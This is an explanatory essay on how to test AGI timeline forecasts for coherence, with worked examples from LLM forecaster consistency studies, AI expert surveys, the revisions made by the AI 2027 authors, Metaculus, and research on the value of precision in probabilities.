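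Researchers have developed measures of incoherence for forecasts made by language models. These models usually receive each question separately, so their answers can contradict each other.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks, including the rules above for conditional probabilities and for milestones that require one another. Two other checks require that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and that two wordings of the same question get the same answer. The forecasters tested used eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of these forecasters answered 500 groups of related questions for each check.

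Their *arbitrage metric* is the profit that a trader can guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Unlike the tickets above, these bets have prices that move as the trader buys. Moving the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\ln p' - \ln p$ if the event happens, and $\ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Against the speaker who gave 60% and 50%, the trader does best by moving both prices to just over 55%, which guarantees a profit of about 0.010. That is far below the 0.10 from the tickets because the price moves against the trader. It is also almost exactly the threshold between passing and failing, which Paleka and colleagues set at 0.01 to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

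This metric penalizes inconsistencies near 0% and 100% more heavily. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, while another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals miss 100% by 10 points, but the guaranteed profits are about 0.010 and 0.057. The second forecaster's answers imply both an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, which differ by a factor of eleven.

A second measure, the *frequentist metric*, is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurred. It counts how many standard deviations the real forecasts are from what such a simulation would typically give. Both measures rise gradually with the size of the conflict. This matters because a model may give a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next, and Paleka and colleagues don't consider that a reason to discard the model.

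Consistency correlated positively with accuracy for every forecaster analyzed, excluding those that did worse than answering 50% every time. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as the one for conditional probabilities, but other checks carried little information. One reason may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites but fails the one for conditional probabilities, since $0.5 \times 0.5$ isn't 0.5.

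We can't safely conclude that a coherent speaker is probably right about AGI. The questions with known answers all resolved within a few months in 2024, and Paleka and colleagues only hypothesize that their findings extend to longer horizons. They have released 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, which should eventually help test this. They also built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers by trading its related forecasts against each other. It did better on the checks it was optimized for, but it didn't improve on other checks or become more accurate.

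Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They had GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast clusters of related questions. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a cluster and their reasoning, and revise the forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure.

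The nearest coherent repair removed all the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The geometric guarantee applies to the whole cluster, while this score covers only the original question in each. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their own model, its improvement shrank to 2.7%. Averaging ten separate runs of GPT-5.1 improved the score by 6.6%, so part of the benefit may come simply from having more forecasts. Even so, the result supports asking speakers for their reasons when two of their numbers conflict, since the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which one to change.

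### Two questions about full automation

The best-known conflict in AI timing forecasts comes from surveys that put two different questions to different people. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them about *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 others about the *full automation of labor*, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to disregard work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

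Pooling the answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

The gap appears in every wave of the survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest wave. The answers date from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

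| Wave | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. All tasks is then the milestone $A$ that requires all occupations, $B$, so $A$ can't be more likely than $B$ by the same date. But in the 2023 wave, the chance for tasks was 50% by 2047, while the chance for occupations didn't reach 20% until 2051, according to Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts. The two chances for 2047 therefore conflict by more than 30 points, three times the conflict in the worked example.

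However, nobody in the survey contradicted themselves, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person only one of the two questions. With random assignment, the two groups should hold much the same views, so the gap of decades between their answers shows a framing effect at the group level.

The pooled curves are averages of individual curves, and no person's two probabilities can be more than 100 points apart. For the average conflict in 2047 to exceed 30 points, more than 30% of respondents would therefore have to give conflicting probabilities for that year if they answered both questions as they would answer each alone. This rough calculation assumes that respondents accept the logical link between tasks and occupations, and it ignores sampling error. It doesn't identify which respondents would give conflicting answers, and many of them might notice the conflict and correct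 it if they saw both questions together.

#### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents got *fixed-probabilities* questions, which asked for the number of years until the chance of the milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got *fixed-years* questions, which asked for the chance of the milestone within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person saw only one form throughout. For all tasks, the pooled 50% date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years.

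The raw median answers, which Adamczewski reports, show the same pattern before anyone fits a curve:

| Milestone | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance within a fixed number of years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20, 50 | 10% within 10, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70, 100 | 0% within 10, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For all tasks twenty years ahead, one form of the question gives a 50% chance and the other 30%. The effect also appears for single occupations. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could fully automate the job of retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked for the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

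Nobody has established which form is more accurate, as a preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says. It gives the two forms equal weight, so the published 2047 is a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree, though he thinks pooling is still needed to get a useful result.

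Readers mostly see only one of the two conflicting dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that an analyst should look up the original question before comparing a quoted survey date with anything else.

The same caution applies to interviews. "When will there be an even chance of AGI?" and "How likely is AGI by 2040?" are about the same probability distribution, but the survey suggests that the second question tends to produce later forecasts. If one person's answers to the two questions conflict, the answers are strictly incoherent. The framing effect explains the conflict but doesn't show which answer is closer to what the person believes.

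### Innocent explanations

A failed test shows that the claims conflict as the analyst has written them down. The speaker may have meant something else, and the analyst can often work out how different the meaning would have to be for the claims to be consistent.

**Different definitions.** The speaker who gave $A$ 60% and $B$ 50% may have used "every remote job" loosely, to mean nearly all of them, excluding some such as the hardest programming jobs. $A$ could then happen without $B$, so the two probabilities would not conflict. Grace and colleagues suggest something similar for their survey. Respondents may have imagined physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have given the date when employers would actually automate every occupation, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Either could make the date for occupations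 later, but nobody has measured by how much.

Two statements can also use the same term with different meanings. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* used "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under the later definition, machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone could give 2040 for the first and 2080 for the second without contradiction.

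**Unstated conditions.** Perhaps the speaker's 60% for $A$ assumed that governments wouldn't intervene, while the 50% for $B$ allowed for intervention. If intervention made $A$ impossible, the unconditional chance of $A$ would be 0.6 times the chance of no intervention. About a 17% chance of intervention would bring it down to 50%. That is quite plausible, so it would be worth asking the speaker about it.

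Only the survey's question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If we treat the group as a single forecaster, the unconditional chance for tasks by 2047 is at least 0.5 times the chance of no major disruption. The unconditional chance could be below 20% only if the chance of major disruption exceeded 60%.

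**Earlier questions.** Respondents who got the occupations question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues think that working through specific examples might have changed the final answer. It seems likely to have made the answer later, since respondents had just been thinking about the hardest case. Asking interviewees about obstacles to AGI before asking for a date may have the same effect.

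**Rounding.** If the speaker rounds to the nearest ten, 60% could be as low as 55% and 50% as high as 55%, so the two claims are barely compatible. Rounding to the nearest five would not reconcile them, because $A$ would be at least 57.5% and $B$ at most 52.5%. Speakers who use figures like 35% or 85% elsewhere are probably not rounding to tens. The ambiguity of "by 2030" can also matter, because a steep curve can rise by 10 points within a year.

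**Pooling.** A group's averages can fail the multiplication rule even if every member obeys it, as with the medians in the LEAP survey. But pooling cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because if each person's probability for occupations were at least as high as their probability for tasks, the same would be true of the averages.

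## Checking statements made over several years

Claims made on the same day have to fit one set of probabilities, but claims made three years apart don't have to, because the speaker has since learned at least that the milestone didn't arrive in that time. The first step in checking them is therefore to update the old arrival curve on that fact alone. The second is to judge whether other news could explain the rest of the change.

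### "Three years away", three years later

Suppose the invented speaker gave "an even chance within three years, 90% within fifteen" and, three years later, again gives an even chance within three years. The two statements may be consistent, even though they sound contradictory.

If a curve $F$ was right at the start and the milestone hasn't arrived by time $s$, the probability of arrival by a later time $t$ becomes

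$$F(t \mid T > s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}.$$

After three years, half of the speaker's original probability is gone. The new median is the date by which half of the remainder is gone too, which is where the old curve reaches 75%. The two claims place that date anywhere between year three and year fifteen, so the new median wait could be almost nothing or almost twelve years. The fitted curves give narrower answers:

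| Curve | Old curve reaches 75% | New median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, three-year median | year 6.0 | 3.0 years |
| Lognormal | year 7.0 | 4.0 years |
| Weibull | year 7.6 | 4.6 years |

With a constant hazard, the wait never changes, so a speaker with no other news should keep saying "three years." On the other two curves, the wait should have grown, so repeating "three years" is justified only by some good news, though one impressive new model could be enough. The lognormal curve now gives a 42% chance of arrival in the next three years. Raising that to 50% takes evidence that is about 1.4 times as likely if the milestone is less than three years away as if it is further off. On the Weibull curve, the chance is 37%, and the evidence has to be about 1.7 times as likely.

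The speaker's two claims fit a constant hazard only if the probability of "never" starts at about 8%. The median wait then grows to 3.5 years and the probability of "never" doubles to 16%, because each year without arrival makes "never" more likely. After nine years, the probability of "never" is 49% and the median wait is almost fourteen years.

Repeating a forecast years later is much harder to defend if the original was narrow. If someone says "two to five years" and means an 80% range on a lognormal curve, the median is 3.2 years. Three years later, if the event hasn't happened and there is no other news, the median remaining wait should be about eleven months. If the range covered only 50% of the probability, the remaining wait should be 1.8 years. A speaker who says "two to five years" again has therefore either had news that points to a later date or forgotten the earlier forecast.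 An analyst can't judge a repeated forecast without knowing how uncertain the first one was, and short quotations usually leave that out.

### What a rolling deadline costs

A speaker can be coherent for decades and still be wrong the whole time. Someone whose median is always three years away gives a 12.5% chance to nine years without arrival, since $0.5^3 = 0.125$. If that happens, the speaker hasn't contradicted themselves, but something they thought unlikely has occurred.

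That should make listeners trust the speaker less. A skeptic who gave each three-year period only a 20% chance of arrival would have given nine years without arrival a probability of $0.8^3 = 51\%$, about four times the speaker's. A listener who initially found both equally credible should now put about 80% on the skeptic's view.

Counting every expired deadline as a separate failure overstates this evidence. If the speaker repeated the forecast every year, seven of their three-year deadlines have expired by the end of year nine, and treating these as seven separate failures would give a probability of $0.5^7$, or 0.8%. But the seven periods overlap, and all seven forecasts failed because of the same nine quiet years, so the correct figure is still 12.5%. It would fall to 0.8% if "three years away" meant an 80% chance each time, because three separate periods would then have a probability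 of $0.2^3$.

### The probability that shouldn't drift

A coherent speaker can't expect to change their mind in a known direction about whether the milestone will arrive by a fixed date. A speaker who expected to give a higher probability next year would already have a reason to give it today. If $p_t$ is the probability at time $t$ of arrival by, say, the end of year five, then

$$E[p_{t+1}] = p_t.$$

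Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. The average covers everything that could happen in the meantime, including arrival.

The invented speaker's lognormal curve gives a 66% chance that the milestone arrives by year five. The milestone has a 19% chance of arriving in the first year, which would raise that probability to 100%. Otherwise it falls to $(0.658 - 0.191)/0.809 = 58\%$. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is $0.191 \times 1 + 0.809 \times 0.577$, which is 66% again.

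If there is no other news, each year that passes without AGI should lower a forecaster's probability that it will arrive by a fixed date. A forecaster who goes from 66% to 58% over a year therefore hasn't changed their mind. One who stays at 66% needs new evidence that AGI will come sooner, about as strong as the evidence needed to repeat "three years" above.

By contrast, a speaker can coherently expect their own median date to move later. On the lognormal curve, it moves from year 3.0 to year 4.1 after one year without arrival. If we also include the cases in which the milestone arrives that year, using the arrival date as the median, the average is still 3.4. Non-arrival can only push a median later, so a median that moves earlier always reflects other news or a rethink.

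### Testing movement against uncertainty

People can also change their minds too much or too little. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing what the right beliefs were. It uses two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability,

$$M = \sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2.$$

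*Uncertainty* is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A person moves too much if they keep changing their mind without becoming surer, and too little if they become very sure with hardly any movement.

The speaker's first year shows the two quantities balancing:

| First year | Chance | Probability by year five | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
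|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives | 19% | 66% → 100% | 0.117 | 0.225 |
| No arrival | 81% | 66% → 58% | 0.007 | −0.019 |
| Average | | 66% | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should have. Overreacting to news and neglecting one's earlier beliefs both produce too much movement. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler later found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). Most news about AGI timing is weak evidence, so some excess movement would be normal.

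The test needs a stream of probabilities for one yes-or-no event with a fixed date and definition, and it needs many of them. The rule of thumb for the ordinary version is a total movement of at least 3. A change of ten percentage points contributes only 0.01, so reaching that total would take 300 such changes. A separate bound works on a single stream, but for a forecast that starts at 50%, movement must exceed 2.69 to reject correct updating with 95% confidence. A single stream can't show that someone changed their probabilities too little.

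The "no arrival" row of the table shows a further problem with AGI forecasts. The speaker made no mistakes, yet movement was positive while uncertainty rose. The average balances only if it includes cases where AGI arrived, and any record collected before AGI exists lacks them. A fair test would have to use smaller milestones, some of which have already been reached.

Uncertainty about the date itself can also grow for good reasons. A reader asked whether another year of data should make the *AI 2027* team surer about when AI will automate coding. AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that longer timelines could make the team less sure, because they spread the probability over more years in the right tail.

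Published dates can't replace probabilities in this test. Augenblick and Rabin show that no stream of expected values is suspicious on its own. Jumping back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 would be strange if the only possible outcomes were 0 and 1, but unremarkable if they ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. A median date has the same problem of scale, and coherent forecasters expect it to move later anyway. So the test can't show whether a forecaster who has published only medians has been consistent.

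### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, have unusually complete public records of their AGI forecasts. AI Futures Project compiled their median dates for AGI up to January 2026, with a source for most of Kokotajlo's entries. The table omits Kokotajlo's dates before 2021, two of which were converted from statements such as "30% by 2040". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians then moved earlier by about a year and a half. The last row shows the January dates minus this shift.

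| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July – August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

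The milestone varies somewhat between statements. Kokotajlo's 2023 statement was about automating 99% of remote jobs, and the one from April 2025 was about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The latest rows are about AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, although two years had passed without arrival. If his uncertainty had been as wide as the invented speaker's, those two years alone would have moved the median to about the end of 2029. With a lognormal spread half as wide, they would have moved it only to late 2027. He must therefore have had a fairly narrow distribution, or evidence for earlier arrival that offset the wait. Over the following year, his median moved about three and a half years later. With the wide spread, non-arrival explains about one of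 those years. Kokotajlo credited the February 2025 change mainly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, though he suspected that a slowdown in one kind of AI training had primed him to accept it.

Lifland's medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. This would be incoherent if he could have predicted it, since he should then have made the whole change at once. He also gave some probabilities for a fixed date, which help to judge how surprising the change was. In 2021 he gave a little more than 10% to transformative AI by 2036, and in July 2022 about 20%. By December 2024 his median for AGI was 2032, so his probability for 2036 was above 50%. Someone at 10% who updates correctly has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%, because a higher chance would push the average of their future beliefs above 10%. Lifland's change was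 therefore surprising given his earlier probabilities, but not extremely so, even ignoring the difference between transformative AI and AGI. He said in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of AI models, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. He had also been discounting short timelines in 2021 because he thought the people drawn to AI safety were biased toward them.

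Some of the revisions came from rethinking old evidence. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 followed corrections to the team's own model, and the April 2026 update relied partly on new AI systems and partly on further analysis of existing data. The rule about predictable drift describes an ideal reasoner who draws every conclusion immediately, which real people don't do. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed his medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after thinking more carefully and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Changes of a few months in anybody's median may come only from this kind of rethinking.

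### The return to 2027

The largest recent revision came in November 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

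These dates can't extend the table above, because they concern a different milestone. For AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, the new forecasts were between 35% and 65% before 2028. The distribution of Kokotajlo's that Toby Ord discusses gave it 27% by the end of 2028, and so less than 27% before 2028. This looks like a clear rise, but the forecasts may also have been made under different assumptions. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the new timelines slightly shorter. They also said that AI Futures Project's forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that its earlier ones had been unclear on this. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out arrival before 2028, a 35% forecast that assumes no such slowdown becomes 28% overall. That is still higher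 than the old probability, so a change of assumption on this scale could explain only part of the revision, even at the low end of the range.

A sudden, large revision like this one can be correct. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report an acceleration to which even their most aggressive model had assigned a chance of less than 4%. When something that unlikely happens, a coherent forecaster should doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster puts 80% on a model that assigns some observation a 4% chance, and the remaining 20% on an alternative that assigns it 40%. Once the observation is made, the alternative's share rises to $0.08/(0.08 + 0.032) = 71\%$.

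This depends on the observation being sound. Lifland and colleagues note that METR wouldn't be surprised by a true speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. Outsiders therefore can't check how strong the signal was. Naam also presents contrary data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the length of real research tasks AI can do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's measurements imply.

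The opposite complaint is that the revision came too late. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, yet thinks many forecasters were making up for an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. If forecasters could have predicted METR's findings, they should have updated before the report appeared. The 4% figure shows that the team's model didn't predict them, but not whether the evidence available in August should have led to a different model.

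### Metaculus

In August 2025, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of April 2027 for "weakly general AI", a milestone the site defines by a set of tests. By July 2026, the median date was August 2028. It had slipped by about sixteen months in eleven months, so the wait had grown from about twenty months to twenty-five.

The slip in the median may reflect growing pessimism, but non-arrival alone could explain nearly all of it, depending on the spread. If we treat the community as a single forecaster with the invented speaker's wide spread, non-arrival would have moved the median to about June 2028. With a spread half as wide, it would have moved the median only to about July 2027, and bad news would have to explain the remaining year. We can't tell from the two medians which explanation is right. The community's probability of arrival by the end of 2027, recorded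 on both dates, would be more informative, though it would still mix changes of mind with the effect of people joining and leaving the forecast.

### An old mode against a new median

A reporter who compares two different statistics can see a delay in the forecast even when the speaker hasn't changed their mind. The invented speaker's lognormal curve has its mode about seven months after the statement and its median three years after it. If a newspaper reports the mode one day and the median the next, the forecast appears to slip by 2.4 years.

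Something like this happened to Kokotajlo in January 2026, when the Guardian and others reported that he had delayed his forecast. The month before, his team had published a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Guardian reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The story did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that some of the team expected later ones.

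AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared its old mode with the new model's output at median parameter values. They had also treated that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default settings were Lifland's. The apparent delay depends heavily on the pair of dates:

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his later mode | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
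| Kokotajlo's median with his later median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with his later median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his later median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| The scenario's year with the reported date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

The later mode comes from the distribution that Ord discusses. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the model's shift was large, but they exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had moved. AI Futures Project concedes that the comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

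In November 2025, Kokotajlo gave his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus then wrote, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. If the decade ends with 2029, a median in 2030 does put the chance of AGI this decade below 50%, though perhaps not far below. Marcus also claimed, as his own view, that AGI is not coming in President Trump's second term. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reports it, gave a 28% chance of AGI arriving in that term.

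### Setting the scenario in the modal year

Much of this confusion comes from the decision to set *AI 2027* in 2027. Lifland said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction "and because it would be annoying to change".

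A detailed scenario has to be set in a particular year, and the mode is a natural choice because it is the most likely one. A median often includes time for delays that are individually unlikely, such as a war or a failed training run, so a scenario without them will finish earlier than the median. Lifland also points out that working through specific claims is useful even when each is improbable, although vague claims are more likely to be true. If the purpose is to warn people, a date can deserve attention even when its probability is well under 50%.

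The case against the title is that readers will take the year in it as a deadline. A modal year will usually be wrong even if the forecaster is well calibrated. On the invented speaker's lognormal curve, the most likely twelve-month period has only a 22% chance of containing the arrival. Critics fear that if 2027 passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss both the authors and their warning. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so a scenario set in 2029 or 2030 would have represented the team's views better.

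Using the modal year seems defensible, but the medians should have appeared beside it. AI Futures Project says that it stressed its uncertainty several times in the original text. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) only added a note near the top of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The note explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat longer, but the January headlines still appeared.

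## How much precision a rough estimate can bear

The invented speaker gave an "even chance within three years, 90% within fifteen." The lognormal curve fitted to those figures implies a 19% chance of arrival in the first year and a most likely date seven months away, neither of which the speaker stated. Critics call this *false precision* because it makes a loose remark look like a measurement. But leaving the remark in words also loses information, and experiments have measured how much.

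### Beliefs the speaker never stated

People often form a probability only when asked for one, and the number they give may not be a probability at all. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied forecasts made 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They suspected that some people judge how prone a country is to, say, build a nuclear weapon, and then turn that impression into a number. The impression is the same for any period, so the number hardly changes. They give the example of a forecaster who says 50% for five years and 60% for both ten and twenty-five. With a constant hazard, 50% in five years would mean 75% in ten and 97% in twenty-five. If somebody answered questions about AGI this way, a curve through the answers would show a large never-mass that the person may not believe in.

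In its review of published AI timelines, Epoch AI found that many forecasters had given only a few points, so it filled the gaps with gamma curves. It warned readers that it expected that the fitted values "will not correctly capture the beliefs of the respondents in some important ways".

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two points and ignored the first. Its curve gives 24% by 2030 and, by interpolation between its published values, at least 30% by 2036. This is consistent with "more than 10%", but few people who believed 30% would put it that way. The curve reaches 90% in 2241, whereas a lognormal curve that starts in 2021 and passes through the same two points reaches it in about 2340 and gives 19% by 2030. Karnofsky's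 forecast stopped at 2100, so the difference between those dates comes entirely from the choice of formula. If he thought there was more than a 10% chance that transformative AI would never arrive, his probability would not reach 90% at any date.

Tom Adamczewski takes this complaint further when he remarks that expert opinion on AI dates might be called "undefined or unstable", since the same experts might give dates decades apart depending on the question. In AI Impacts' analysis, he answers that purists who refuse to combine the questions about tasks and occupations would also have to separate answers given as years from answers given as probabilities. He combines them all, but wants the spread of opinion shown. Earlier graphs of the survey had a 95% interval around the average curve, and this interval was narrow because so many people answered. The experts themselves disagreed widely,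 and the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

Vague milestones also limit precision. Toby Ord observes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people may have trouble naming the year AI passed their threshold, even after it has. If the date is uncertain by one year either way, the 66% for year five on the invented speaker's lognormal curve could be anywhere from 59% to 71%.

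### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favorable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this case and also quotes an intelligence textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

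The Brier score gives one answer. If an event's true probability is $p$ and a forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Stating 70% when the true probability is 60% raises the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25, which is 4% worse. A similar error near certainty has a much larger relative effect, and stating 83% when the true probability is 95% makes the expected score 30% worse.

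Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored. Their data covers 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the probability scale into categories, moved every forecast to the middle of its category, and compared the Brier scores before and after. The table gives the average increase in error.

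| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, from the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two, like "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their errors were so small. A forecast of 97% for something that happens scores 0.0009. Moving it to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, about 70 times as much. A few questions also raise the averages, and the median loss for superforecasters with two categories was 142%.

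Two or three categories are clearly too few. But rounding to the 2015 guidelines' seven categories reduced accuracy by less than 1% across all forecasters, so the study offers little support for distinguishing 64% from 66%. For forecasts close to 0% or 100%, this rounding slightly improved the median score. Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal categories each person could use before finer ones stopped giving a detectable improvement. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. In the simplest version of the analysis, an otherwise average forecaster managed between three and four, partly because small improvements are hard to detect in one person's record.

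The skill didn't depend on education or numeracy, and people with an hour's training in probability could use more categories. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but she weighed them against the drawbacks of using words or too few categories in geopolitical forecasting. Exact numbers might also bias the people who produce or read them, though Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that researchers have rarely tested this rigorously.

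The rounding study made numerical forecasts less precise, whereas someone converting a public statement has only imprecise wording to start from. Recording "probably" as 75% can't restore what the speaker left out, and it produces the kind of midpoint that scored worse in the study. The results are therefore a good reason to ask speakers for numbers, but a much weaker reason to supply numbers for them. Scoring a forecast still requires a number, however, and *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* infers one from the wording of vague forecasts.

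### From elections to AGI

Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. The losses from rounding were similar at shorter and longer horizons, but Friedman and colleagues say the data can't show what happens over several years.

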